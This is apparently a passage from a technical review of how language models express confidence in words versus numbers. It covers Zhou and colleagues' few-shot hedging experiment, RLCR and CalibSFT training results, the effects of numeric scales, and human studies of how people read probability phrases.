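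Guessing by coin flip scores below 0.5 when one kind of answer is much more common than the other. Zhou and colleagues do not state the split, but if, for illustration, 20 of the 100 answers call for a hedge and 80 do not, hedging half of each group at random gives 10 correct hedges and 40 unnecessary ones. For the hedged answers, precision is 10/50 = 0.2 and recall is 10/20 = 0.5, so F1 is 0.29. For the bare answers, precision is 40/50 = 0.8 and recall is 40/80 = 0.5, so F1 is 0.62. The average is 0.45, the same as the published figure.

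On this split, a model that never hedged would score 0.44, about the same as the coin. A model that hedged at random but less often than the coin would do better than either. GPT-3 probably hedged less often than the coin. When the hedge came after the answer, its accuracy was 73.8% on hedged answers, 82.9% on unhedged answers and 80.0% overall. If all three figures cover the same answers, it hedged about 32% of them. A model that hedged 32 of the 100 answers at random would score about 0.49.

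The highest score is also partly due to chance. If five phrases were each used at random in this way, the best would typically score about 0.55. On these assumptions, the best hedge's 0.56 is hardly evidence of learning, and the average of 0.52 is only slightly above what random hedging would give.

A model could score 0.56 on the same split by hedging 9 of the 20 answers that call for a hedge and 23 of the 80 that don't. It would hedge more often when unsure (45% against 29%), but it would still leave most of its uncertain answers unhedged, and most of its hedges would be on answers that didn't need them.

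Macro-F1 could also hide real learning, because it penalizes a model for using a phrase too rarely, even if every use is well placed. Suppose that 80 of the 100 answers qualify for a certainty marker and a model marks only the 30 it is most confident of. Every marker is correct, but 50 qualifying answers go unmarked, so the model scores 0.49, the same as the average for GPT-3's certainty markers. The entropy figures rule out this explanation for GPT-3, because its most confident answers would have had an entropy near zero, whereas the answers it marked as certain averaged 0.461, not far below the control.

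### Why average entropy can differ when single decisions are near chance

The entropy results look much better than the macro-F1 scores. GPT-3's entropy was higher when it hedged and lower when it added a certainty marker, and both differences were significant. Zhou and colleagues calculated entropy from the five most probable predictions for each token and conclude that it is "well-calibrated to the expressions of uncertainty".

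These results are compatible with the low scores because a significance test on entropy compares two averages, while macro-F1 depends on whether GPT-3 got each answer right. With enough answers, the test can detect a small difference between groups that overlap almost completely.

Suppose entropy follows a bell curve in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.6 and the published averages of 0.699 for hedged answers and 0.522 for bare ones. With 160 hedged answers and 340 bare ones, the difference would be about three times its standard error, which is clearly significant. But a randomly chosen hedged answer would have higher entropy than a randomly chosen bare one only 58% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

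Sampling adds more noise. Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-3 at a temperature of 1, so it drew each token at random in proportion to its probability. If GPT-3 gives "I think" a 45% chance after an uncertain answer and a 29% chance after a confident one, its tendency to hedge depends on its uncertainty, but whether it hedges on any single question is still largely a matter of chance. Measuring the phrase's probability, instead of checking whether it appeared, would remove this noise. Lin and colleagues did something similar in their few-shot test by averaging over GPT-3's five most probable numbers, which gave the numbers an advantage over the phrases.

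"Well-calibrated" is therefore too strong a description of the entropy results, but they are somewhat informative. The phrase came after the answer, so it cannot have caused the earlier spread of probabilities. The phrase GPT-3 produced must have depended, at least weakly, on its uncertainty or on something correlated with it, such as the obscurity of the question.

The certainty markers also show that a model's wording can track its uncertainty (faithful calibration) without tracking its accuracy (factual calibration). GPT-3 was slightly more likely to write "Undoubtedly" when its probability was spread over fewer alternatives, but those answers were about as accurate as the others. The entropy difference was nearly as large for certainty markers as for hedges, at 0.156 against 0.177.

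### Two definitions of confidence

The examples and the scoring used different measures of confidence. Zhou and colleagues chose the phrases in the examples by the probability of the correct answer (probability-on-gold), but they scored GPT-3's own phrases by the probability of its most likely token, whether or not that token was correct.

Suppose GPT-3 gives Lyon a 0.7 probability of being the capital of France and Paris 0.2. Probability-on-gold is 0.2, so the hedge version would use "Paris. I think" as the example for this question. If the same question appears in the test and GPT-3 answers "Lyon", the scoring is based on the 0.7 probability of its most probable token, so the expected answer has no hedge. "Lyon. I think" therefore counts as a mistake, even though Lyon is wrong and the hedge would be a useful warning. In the certainty version, "Lyon. Undoubtedly" counts as a success.

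The two measures can also disagree in the other direction when an answer has several accepted forms. In the earlier *Huckleberry Finn* case, probability-on-gold is 0.55, so the example would have no hedge. But the most probable token, "Twain", has a probability of only 0.42, so the answer would be scored as needing a hedge.

This mismatch is a flaw, but it can't by itself explain scores as low as 0.56. The Lyon problem arises only for wrong answers, which made up about a fifth of the total. If GPT-3 had learned the rule in the examples perfectly, it would have hedged whenever probability-on-gold was below 0.5. In the worst case on the 80/20 split used above, the most probable token would have a probability above 0.5 for all 20 wrong answers. GPT-3 would then hedge those 20 as well as the 20 answers that should be hedged under the scoring rule. Its macro-F1 would be 0.76, far above the published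 scores.

The mismatch may have done more harm by affecting what GPT-3 learned from the examples. GPT-3 cannot follow a rule based on probability-on-gold at test time because it isn't given the correct answer. At best it can base its hedges on its confidence in its own answer, but the examples contradict that rule on questions like the one about Lyon.

### Correct answers in every example

Every example in the prompt appears to have given the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues do not state this, but all the examples they print have correct answers, and they describe finding GPT-3's probability for the right answer, such as "Paris", and then adding the phrase to the example.

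If so, nothing in the prompt connected hedging with error, because every answer was correct, with or without "I think" after it. The answers differed only in the probability GPT-3 had assigned to them, which the prompt did not include. GPT-3 had to infer that the hedged questions were the ones that were harder for it.

Lin and colleagues' prompt was more informative because it included GPT-3's own answers, right or wrong. In one printed example, the answer to "What is 247 less than 4895?" is 2352, with a confidence of 0%. The correct answer is 4648, so the example links a wrong answer to low confidence. Difficulty was also easier to see, because arithmetic questions with more digits are usually harder, while trivia questions have no such visible sign.

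Using correct answers in the examples creates a further problem for hedges. In many of the hedged examples, probability-on-gold was so low that GPT-3 would probably have given a different answer. The examples might therefore have taught it to hedge low-probability answers. At test time, GPT-3 usually wrote its most probable answer, so it rarely had such an answer to hedge.

The fine-tuning data described in *R-Tuning* (2023) also pairs each question's correct answer with an expression of whether the model is confident. Fine-tuning on many such cases could still make the pattern clear, but ambiguity matters more with 48 examples in a prompt.

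Yona and colleagues later ran a few-shot test whose examples did not have this problem. For each model, they matched the wording of the examples to the model's certainty, using two decisive answers it was certain of and two hedged answers it was unsure of. They added these to an instruction to hedge when uncertain and averaged the results over three random choices of examples. A model that never hedges would get a cMFG of 0.5. The five models scored between 0.52 and 0.63 on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and things, and between 0.53 and 0.57 on questions that people had typed into Google.

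Adding the examples to the instruction raised GPT-4's score on PopQA from 0.58 to 0.63 but lowered Gemini Ultra's from 0.70 to 0.53, so matching the examples to the model's certainty was not enough to solve the problem. But four examples may be too few. In the arithmetic experiment, GPT-3's percentages began to improve only with about 25 examples, and Yona and colleagues leave open whether prompts with many more examples would work. In the *MetaFaith* experiments on 16 models, Liu and colleagues also found that few-shot examples helped but did not consistently bring a substantial improvement.

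### No numbers on the same questions

Zhou and colleagues conclude that methods developed for numbers "do not transfer well" to phrases. That comparison requires results for both, but they report no condition in which GPT-3 learned to write percentages for the same trivia questions. The result for numbers comes from Lin and colleagues' experiments on arithmetic.

GPT-3 might have done just as badly on these questions if it had given percentages instead of hedges. The 48 correct answers, the fixed set of examples and the lack of visible differences in difficulty could have affected percentages too. If so, the experiment would show that the method does not transfer well from arithmetic to trivia, but little about hedges themselves.

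In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues used numbers, but only in the prompts. They gave GPT-3 prompts such as "What is the capital of Belarus? I'm 90% sure it's..." and checked how often it completed them correctly. The numbers matched its accuracy poorly, with an expected calibration error between 0.30 and 0.50. After "I'm 90% sure it's", GPT-3 answered only 57% of the TriviaQA questions correctly. Accuracy usually peaked when the prompt gave a figure between 70% and 90% and fell when it gave 100%, possibly because people often say "100% certain" for emphasis.

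These results concern how GPT-3 responds to numbers that someone else has written. They don't supply the missing comparison, because the model could respond badly to such numbers and still learn to write well-calibrated ones. They do show that, for this model, putting a number in a sentence didn't guarantee calibration.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, made the kind of comparison that the experiment lacks, though without worked examples. They asked ChatGPT the same TriviaQA questions in two formats, and it gave its confidence as a percentage in one and as a phrase from a fixed list, such as "Likely" or "Almost certain", in the other. They converted the phrases to probabilities using values from a survey of people. ECE was 0.068 for the percentages and 0.062 for the phrases, so there was no sign that the phrases were less well calibrated. However, these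 phrases were confidence labels, so the result does not settle whether ChatGPT could hedge within a sentence.

### Other differences from the arithmetic experiment

Replacing percentages with phrases was only one of many changes. The table compares the few-shot experiments.

| | Lin and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Arithmetic, in sub-tasks of varying difficulty | Trivia with one-token answers |
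| Answers in the examples | GPT-3's own, right or wrong | Apparently always correct |
| Source of the confidence label | GPT-3's accuracy on similar questions | GPT-3's probability for the correct answer |
| Examples in the prompt | Up to 50, drawn afresh for each test question | 48, with no redrawing described |
| What GPT-3 learned to write | A percentage | One phrase or nothing |
| What the researchers scored | A weighted average of the five most probable tokens | Whether the phrase appeared |
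| Standard of comparison | Whether the answer was correct | Whether the top token's probability was above 0.5 |
| Main measure | Squared error and calibration error | Macro-F1 |

Lin and colleagues based their labels on GPT-3's accuracy, whereas Zhou and colleagues based theirs on token probabilities, which may themselves be poorly calibrated. In Zhou and colleagues' test, GPT-3's average probability for its answer was 67% when the hedge came after the answer, but 80% of those answers were correct. An answer just below the 0.5 threshold may therefore have had a better than even chance of being right. Even a model that followed the threshold exactly would have hedged some answers that a model calibrated to accuracy would have left unhedged.

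Fresh examples may also matter. If the 48 trivia examples stayed in the same order throughout, the last one could have made GPT-3 more or less likely to use the phrase on every question, as happened with fixed sets of arithmetic examples.

Choosing whether to add a hedging phrase is simpler than choosing a percentage, because GPT-3 had to learn only one distinction instead of many levels. But the scoring is harsher, because a small error near the threshold counts as much as a large one. Suppose an answer has a 55% chance of being right. A model that states 45% adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to its expected Brier score. If the same model places the answer just below the threshold and hedges it, macro-F1 counts the hedge as a full error, as it would for an answer with a 99% chance of being right.

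A single phrase also leaves out much of what makes hedging useful. GPT-3 never had to choose between "probably" and "maybe", or to show that it was more confident of one hedged answer than of another. Evidence from newer models suggests that choosing between hedges may be harder than deciding whether to hedge at all, which was the only decision GPT-3 had to make. When Liu and Cohan ranked markers by the average intrinsic confidence behind them, most of the 13 models they tested kept a similar order from one dataset to another. But they had counted the absence of a hedge as a marker, and much of the consistency came from it. When they left it out, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it did not fall for every model.

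### How much the result can support

Zhou and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They gave it its own section in the first version of their paper, from February 2023, and used it to recommend that researchers teach models to express uncertainty rather than certainty until more was known. In the version published that December, the experiment is in an appendix.

The evidence is better suited to an appendix. The experiment shows that one model, given one kind of prompt, placed these ten phrases poorly. A prompt may therefore fail for phrases even if a similar one worked for percentages. The recommendation to teach hedges first may still be sensible, since a misplaced "Undoubtedly" can do more harm than a misplaced "I think", but the difference between the two sets of scores doesn't support it.

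The broader claim that phrases are harder to calibrate than numbers is only a hypothesis on this evidence. A direct test would have replaced the phrases in the same 48 examples with percentages and used the same 100 test questions. A third prompt with labels such as "Confidence: low" would have helped to show whether any difficulty came from using words at all or from fitting them into ordinary prose.

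## Does the gap remain when only the form of the answer changes?

Wang and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test of numbers against words. They trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, which rewards correct answers and subtracts a Brier penalty, and varied how the model stated its confidence. In one version it wrote "low", "medium" or "high", in another a whole number from 0 to 9, and in a third a probability such as 0.85. The numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than the words did, but much of this advantage probably came from having more values to choose from.

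That comparison covers only the gap between numbers and confidence labels. The prompt defined each label ("high" meant that the answer was likely correct), and the model never had to fit a hedge into a sentence. Experiments on the separate gap between numbers and hedges in prose control much less.

### Labels against numbers under the same reward

After the model trained on mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight sets of other questions, such as trivia and reading comprehension. The table gives the averages as percentages.

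| Confidence format | Mathematics, ECE | Mathematics, AUROC | Other questions, ECE | Other questions, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium, high | 17.71 | 73.56 | 24.06 | 64.20 |
| Whole number, 0 to 9 | 14.69 | 79.00 | 26.31 | 67.00 |
| Probability, 0.00 to 1.00 | 14.05 | 81.81 | 32.81 | 68.72 |

In mathematics, the labels did worse than the probabilities on both calibration error and AUROC. On the other questions, the labels' calibration error was almost nine points lower, but their AUROC was 4.5 points worse. The AUROC gaps are too large to be explained by random variation in training, since the standard deviation of AUROC was about half a point or less when Wang and colleagues repeated the probability version with three random seeds.

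### The probability behind each label

Computing ECE requires a number for each label, so Wang and colleagues used 0.25 for "low", 0.50 for "medium" and 0.75 for "high". The model could therefore never express more than 75% confidence with labels.

This hurts calibration on easy questions. In the paper's main results, the model that stated probabilities answered about 95% of GSM8K and 91% of MATH-500 correctly. If the model that used labels was equally accurate, its ECE must have been at least 20% on GSM8K and 16% on MATH-500, even if it labeled every answer "high". The stated probabilities had ECEs of 5.6% and 7.5%. These two benchmarks alone would put the labels 2.8 points behind in the average over all eight, compared with a total gap of 3.7 points in mathematics.

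On unfamiliar questions, the same ceiling reduces the labels' calibration error, because the model was overconfident and got only about 44% of them right. If it labels answers with that accuracy "high", which counts as 0.75, the error is 31 points, compared with 51 points if it states 0.95. The labels' lower ECE on these questions is therefore weak evidence that the model judged its answers better. A different marker dictionary could have changed both ECE results even if the labels stayed the same.

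AUROC doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the order of "low", "medium" and "high". It is the better measure here, and it is higher for the numbers on both sets of questions.

### What a coarse scale must cost

Three labels can't convey as much as a hundred numbers, whatever the labels are. Suppose a model knows the exact chance *q* that each answer is right but can state only *K* values, the midpoints of *K* equal intervals. Its expected Brier score rises by the squared distance between *q* and the value it states. If the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that squared distance averages one-twelfth of the squared width of an interval, so

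$$\text{extra Brier loss} = \frac{1}{12K^2}.$$

The increase in Brier score is about 0.009 for three words, 0.003 for five and less than 0.00001 for a hundred. For three words that stand for 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, it rises to about 0.013 because these values are not the midpoints of three equal intervals. These increases are small compared with the Brier score of 0.144 that RLCR with probabilities reached in mathematics. The increase is larger when most answers have probabilities beyond the end of the scale. If the highest available value is 0.75, an answer with a 95% chance of being right has an expected Brier score 0.04 higher than it would if the model could state 0.95.

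A coarse scale doesn't necessarily raise ECE. If "high" covers answers whose chances of being correct are spread evenly between 67% and 100%, then 83% of those answers are right, and a dictionary that maps "high" to 0.83 gives no calibration error.

Switching from percentages to words does lower AUROC, because answers with the same label are tied. Suppose a model states 95%, 85% and 70% for three right answers and 75% and 40% for two wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so AUROC is 83%. If the model instead writes "high" for anything above two-thirds and "medium" for the 40%, three of the six pairs become ties, each counted as half, and AUROC falls to 75%.

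As a rough rule, with *K* labels, ties remove 1/*K*² of the amount by which AUROC exceeds 50%. That is a ninth for three labels and a hundredth for ten. The rule assumes that the labels divide the answers into equal groups and that the chance of being right rises linearly from the lowest-ranked answer to the highest.

The probability scale was also coarser than it looks, because after training with RLCR the model's stated probabilities were only about as varied as seven equally common values. By the rule above, going from seven values to three should lower AUROC by 3.0 points in mathematics and 1.7 on the other questions. The actual gaps were 8.3 and 4.5 points, so coarseness explains a little over a third of each gap if the model used all three labels equally often.

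Having only three labels could explain nearly all of the gap if the model did not use them evenly. If it used only two, in equal shares, the predicted losses would be 7.5 and 4.4 points. Counts of how often the model wrote each label would help settle the matter, but the format comparison doesn't include them.

### Confidence bunched at the top of the scale

Uneven use is likely because Qwen3-8B gave mostly high values before reinforcement learning, whether its answers were right or wrong. Two other open-weight models did the same.

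Wang and colleagues' proof that rare values gain ground slowly rests on a simple formula. If a model states value *i* with probability π*ᵢ*, and that value earns an average reward of *uᵢ* when the average over all values is *J*, the pressure to state it more often is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states 95% in 98 cases out of 100 and 50% in the other two. The correct figure, 50%, earns a better reward, but training pushes the model towards it only about a thirteenth as strongly as it would if the model stated the two figures equally often.

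In CalibSFT, the round of fine-tuning that counters this bunching, the model first answers each training question 50 times. Each answer then gets a confidence target, which is the average of the share of the 50 answers that were right and that answer's own score, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 were right, a right answer gets 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The average target over all 50 answers is 0.6, the same as the share that were right, so the targets don't bias the model's confidence on the question as a whole.

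Many questions are so easy that the model always gets them right, or so hard that it always gets them wrong. As a result, 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues therefore drew 349 examples for each of the 100 target values. The model learned its confidence from all of these examples but its reasoning only from those with right answers, so that it would not imitate its own mistakes.

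The label version replaces targets below one-third with "low", targets of two-thirds or more with "high", and the rest with "medium". Oddly, "medium" then goes to wrong answers on questions the model usually gets right, and to right answers on questions it usually gets wrong. It never appears on questions the model gets right half the time, because the target there is 0.75 for a right answer and 0.25 for a wrong one.

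The next table shows the results of RLCR after CalibSFT.

| Confidence format | Mathematics, ECE | Mathematics, AUROC | Other questions, ECE | Other questions, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium, high | 15.90 | 79.58 | 20.31 | 67.73 |
| Whole number, 0 to 9 | 14.06 | 84.14 | 16.70 | 69.36 |
| Probability, 0.00 to 1.00 | 8.59 | 86.32 | 18.20 | 71.31 |

Every format improved on every measure. The AUROC gap between labels and probabilities shrank from 8.3 to 6.7 points in mathematics and from 4.5 to 3.6 elsewhere. Labels no longer had the lower ECE on unfamiliar questions, as one would expect if that advantage had come from a ceiling on overconfidence. In mathematics the ECE gap grew to 7.3 points, and the ceiling of 0.75 would account for about half of that.

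The whole numbers serve as a control because they are coarser than probabilities but aren't words. Going from ten digits to three labels should remove about 10% of the amount by which AUROC exceeds 50%, and the actual loss was 13% in mathematics and 8% elsewhere. So once the model had learned to use the whole scale, the three words did about as well as we could expect from any three symbols. The digits trailed the probabilities by 6% in mathematics and 9% elsewhere, though their coarseness should account for only about 1%. Using words can't explain that part of the labels' deficit.

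These estimates are rough, and each rests on one published figure per format. A direct check would add a fourth version in which the model could write only 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. Still, the pattern agrees with the arithmetic experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which five arbitrary names did better than percentages in three of four comparisons. Neither experiment shows much of a penalty for using words instead of numbers in a confidence slot.

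### Number scales differ among themselves

A gap between numbers and labels is weak evidence about language if changing the form of the number can affect the results as much as switching to labels does. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested the effect of numerical form by asking six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for their confidence on several numerical scales. They added a seventh model, Llama-3-8B, to compare fine and coarse scales.

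On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those. No model used more than 28 of the 101 values.

To compare the scales, Dai and Wang measured metacognitive efficiency, which is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, given how well the model does the task. A score of 1 means the confidence captures all the available information, and 0 means it captures none. Averaged over the seven models, efficiency was 0.76 on the scale from 0 to 100, 0.82 from 0 to 20 and 0.70 from 0 to 5. The 0 to 5 scale was worst or tied for worst for every model.

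A model that treated the numbers as probabilities could never do worse with a finer scale, since it could ignore the extra values. Yet all seven models did better with 21 values than with 101, which suggests that their habits of writing numbers interfere with how they report confidence. Other results support this. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models still clustered near the top, even though 60 meant no confidence at all. When it ran from 3 to 38, 21% of one model's answers fell well outside the range, and more than half of every model's answers were still multiples of five.

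Dai and Wang did not test words, but they found that a scale of six digits also did clearly worse than finer scales, so the labels' deficit may not be specific to words. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence from 30 models that a wider spread of reported confidence can help rank answers without making the scores calibrated.

Bunching also makes ECE unstable. For the same answers from LLaMA-4-Maverick, Dai and Wang got an ECE of 11.5% with bins of equal width and 7.8% with bins holding equal numbers of answers. That difference is as large as the ECE gap between labels and probabilities in mathematics under plain RLCR. On the scale from 0 to 20, the two methods agreed to within a percentage point.

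### Hedges in prose against numbers

Fewer comparisons use real hedges. Ulmer and colleagues surveyed 53 papers on how models express uncertainty and found that 61% of the methods used numbers, while only 19% included the hedge in the answer itself, as a speaker would.

Their own analysis includes both forms. They put 250 TriviaQA questions to six commercial models in a range of imagined situations, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect facing an interrogator. For numbers they calculated ECE. For epistemic markers they used Yule's Y, a measure of association. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of right and wrong answers with a certainty marker, and *c* and *d* the numbers of right and wrong answers with a hedge, the usual formula is

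$$Y = \frac{\sqrt{ad} - \sqrt{bc}}{\sqrt{ad} + \sqrt{bc}}.$$

Y is 1 when certainty markers appear only with right answers and hedges only with wrong ones, 0 when there is no association, and −1 when the pattern is completely reversed. If 40 of 50 answers marked as certain are right and 20 of 50 hedged answers are right, Y is 0.42.

Both measures varied greatly with the situation, although the questions stayed the same. ECE reached 44% in some cases, and Y ranged from perfect to reversed use of markers. But comparing them can't show which form is better, because they measure different things. Y, like AUROC, measures whether markers and correctness go together, and it needs no marker dictionary. ECE measures how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. The two measures also cover different answers, since the models often chose whether to give a number, a marker, both or neither. Calculating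 AUROC for both forms on the same answers would have allowed a comparison.

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, used the same measures, ECE and AUROC, for hedges and numerical scores. They gave 80 models the multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, with a single prompt that asked for both a numerical score and hedging in the wording. Another language model read each response and rated how uncertain it sounded. Hedges did better than numerical scores on both measures, which is the opposite of what we would expect if hedges lagged behind.

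Some of that lead may come from the judge. Small models often ignored the instructions or expressed no uncertainty. The judge tended to rate such responses as very uncertain, and many of them were wrong, so small models got a high AUROC for hedging they hadn't done. The number and the hedges could also have influenced each other, since both were in the same response.

### Asking for hedges

A second study by several of the same researchers separates how well a model hedges from whether it was asked to hedge. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. They collected hedged answers both by asking the question alone and by adding an instruction to hedge when uncertain. In a third condition, the models gave their confidence as a number. To score the hedges, the researchers trained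 a small model on people's ratings of hedged sentences to estimate how much confidence a typical reader would hear in a new one.

These are the averages over the ten models, in percent.

| Form of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges, question only | 57.9 | 56.0 |
| Hedges, with the instruction | 40.6 | 67.5 |
| Numbers | 54.8 | 66.7 |

Without the instruction to hedge, hedges ranked answers only slightly better than chance and well below numbers. With it, they matched the numbers on AUROC and had a much lower ECE. Models usually state a number only when asked, so the instructed hedges are the fairer comparison. A good part of the gap users see may exist because models don't hedge unprompted.

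The averages hide large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4 had an AUROC of 82% with instructed hedges and 49% with numbers, while GPT-5 had 53% with instructed hedges and 72% with numbers. The paper also gives results for three models on two easier question sets, NQ-Open and PopQA. Instructed hedges had the lower ECE in all six comparisons, but numbers had the higher AUROC in five of them.

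The scoring favours hedges in two ways. First, SimpleQA is so hard that almost any change that lowers a model's confidence also lowers its ECE, and an instruction to hedge lowers confidence. Second, Tao and colleagues left refusals such as "I don't know" out of ECE but counted them as zero confidence for AUROC. A model can therefore raise its AUROC by declining questions it would have got wrong, even if its hedges don't separate likely answers from unlikely ones. Declining those questions is useful, but it is a different skill from choosing between "probably" and "maybe".

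### Training a model to hedge

Tao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to hedge without being instructed to. They sampled ten answers to each of 200 SimpleQA questions, assigned each question one of five confidence levels based on how much its answers disagreed, and had four commercial models write sentences for each level. This produced 8,000 pairs of a question and a suitably hedged answer. The table compares the fine-tuned model with the original on other questions, again in percent.

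| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA, ECE | SimpleQA, AUROC | NQ-Open, ECE | NQ-Open, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 80.7 | 63.4 | 65.9 | 56.9 |
| Hedges, question only | 77.8 | 47.9 | 44.0 | 50.1 |
| Hedges, with the instruction | 71.5 | 66.3 | 40.7 | 56.5 |
| Hedges, after fine-tuning | 75.5 | 57.7 | 28.4 | 73.3 |

On NQ-Open, the fine-tuned hedges did much better than the stated probabilities on both ECE and AUROC. On SimpleQA, they had a better ECE but a worse AUROC, and simply instructing the model to hedge worked better than fine-tuning.

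The improvement came even though the training examples paired hedges with correct answers, as the few-shot examples by Zhou and colleagues apparently did.

The comparison still favors hedges unfairly, because the model had no training in stating numbers. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model to state probabilities and also tested it on NQ-Open, which allows a rough comparison. Its AUROC there was 70.5% with RLCR and 72.2% with CalibSFT added, against 73.3% for the fine-tuned hedges. The two studies differ in their training questions, grading and treatment of refusals, so the small difference means little, but it gives no sign that trained hedges rank answers worse than trained numbers. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, also report that a language model loses almost no information when it rewrites answers with hedges chosen to match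 a calibrated probability.

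## What probability does a hedge stand for?

Tao and colleagues scored hedged answers on SimpleQA by estimating how much confidence a typical reader would infer from each sentence. But readers can differ a lot, and the model that wrote the hedge may use it differently from all of them. Some of the apparent gap between verbal and numerical confidence could therefore come from the probabilities assigned to the hedges rather than from the model.

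### How people read probability words

People use and read "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%, according to the studies Ulmer and colleagues cite. Even a single person takes a phrase to cover a range of probabilities. *Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995) describes an experiment in which people gave the lowest and highest probability each phrase could express. The median range was about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible".

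Taken together, readers' answers put hedges in a consistent order, but individual readers often assign different probabilities to the same hedge. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely the speaker thought the event was. Across 14 expressions, the most common answers rose steadily from the least confident phrase to the most confident. But when people answered in steps of five points, two people chosen at random gave the same answer only about 18% of the time.

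Small changes in a hedge's wording can also change the probability people read into it. According to the table in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, people read "I think it's" as 63%, but "I think" after the answer as 52%. Zhou and colleagues put "I think" after the answer.

How people interpret a hedge also depends on the topic. The US National Weather Service allowed its forecasters to use "chance" only for a 30%, 40% or 50% probability of rain. Budescu and Wallsten report that when weather forecasters read the same word in medical examples, they took it to mean 39% on average for an ankle being sprained rather than broken, but 18% for a flu shot having life-threatening effects. They did not apply their official definition to the new topic, and relied instead on how common they thought each event was. *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) notes that people often ignore such guidelines, so publishing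 a standard table may not help much.

Listeners can also take a phrase to mean a probability closer to 50% than the speaker intended. This happened in one experiment in which people received forecasts in words.

### Are people worse calibrated in words?

None of this shows that people judge probabilities less well in words. In 1983 the psychologist Zimmer argued that they should do better with words, because people had talked about uncertainty long before anyone invented probability theory. In his study, 90 soldiers answered 150 political science questions and seemed less overconfident than people usually are with numbers. But the study used only about five levels of confidence and didn't directly compare words with numbers.

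In *Comparing the Calibration and Coherence of Numerical and Verbal Probability Judgments*, Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993) asked 21 people how confident they were in 600 statements about geography, demography and history, half of them true. Each person answered in words and in numbers, in separate sessions. For the verbal answers, each person used "certain", "toss-up", "impossible" and eight other phrases they chose from a list of 64. The group chose 60 different phrases in all, and only eight of these appeared in more than five people's vocabularies.

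To turn the words into numbers, the researchers measured how well each phrase described different probabilities in the opinion of the person using it. The result is a membership function, μ(*p*), which is 1 where the phrase fits a probability *p* perfectly and 0 where it does not fit at all. One way to get a single value from it is to average the probabilities, weighted by how well the phrase fits them:

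$$W = \frac{\int_0^1 p\,\mu(p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 \mu(p)\,dp}.$$

Another way to turn a hedge into a single probability is to take the peak, the probability that the phrase fits best. Suppose someone rates how well "likely" fits different probabilities, giving 1 to 70% and 0.5 to 60%, 80% and 90%. The peak is 70%, and the average weighted by fit is 74%.

When Wallsten and colleagues converted each person's words to numbers using that person's own dictionary, words and numbers had nearly identical probability scores. People were more overconfident in words, but they also used "toss-up" less often than 50%. Budescu and Wallsten suggest that people with only a vague opinion choose 50% because no outcome can prove it wrong. If so, part of the difference arises because those 50% answers make people seem less overconfident in numbers than they are.

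An earlier experiment also found little difference on average. People saw balls drawn from one of two urns and revised their estimates after each draw. Their estimates in words varied more and so tended to be further from the correct probability. But on average, the words were more accurate than the numbers if each phrase was converted to its peak. If each phrase was converted to its weighted average, people were equally overcautious in revising their estimates in both formats. Whether words had an advantage on average therefore depended on which of two reasonable conversions was used.

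Random error can also make a well-calibrated person look overconfident, as Erev, Wallsten and Budescu showed in 1994. For example, someone's private judgments of 70%, 80% and 90% might be equally common and perfectly calibrated, but a quarter of the reports come out ten points too high and another quarter ten points too low. Two-thirds of the 90% reports then come from private judgments of 90% and one-third from judgments of 80%, so only 87% of those answers are right. Words probably add more of this error than numbers do. When one person described the odds of a gamble to another, the average bid was the same whether the description used words or numbers, but the variance of the bids was 2.44 times as large with words.

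People lose little accuracy by using words instead of numbers, as long as the scorer knows what each person means by them. But studies of language models often use the same dictionary to convert every model's hedges into probabilities.

### How models read other people's hedges

Belem and colleagues gave the same sentences to ten models, and seven matched the human answers significantly better than individual people did. Gemini, the best, agreed with a randomly chosen person 25% of the time, while always giving the most common human answer would have scored 28%. The models had an advantage because their answers varied less than people's, and anyone who stays close to the most common answer will outscore most individuals.

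The models did worse when they knew whether the statement was true. If a speaker says it is "likely" that Lima is the capital of Peru, the listener's own knowledge should not affect how confident the speaker sounds. But for the same expressions, the six best models rated speakers' confidence seven points lower on average when the statements were false than when they were true. For "possible", the gap was almost 50 points. People showed a much smaller effect.

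This bias could distort research on calibration, because many studies use a language model to rate how confident an answer sounds. If the model recognizes that an answer is wrong, it may rate the same words as less confident, which would make the hedges look better calibrated than they are.

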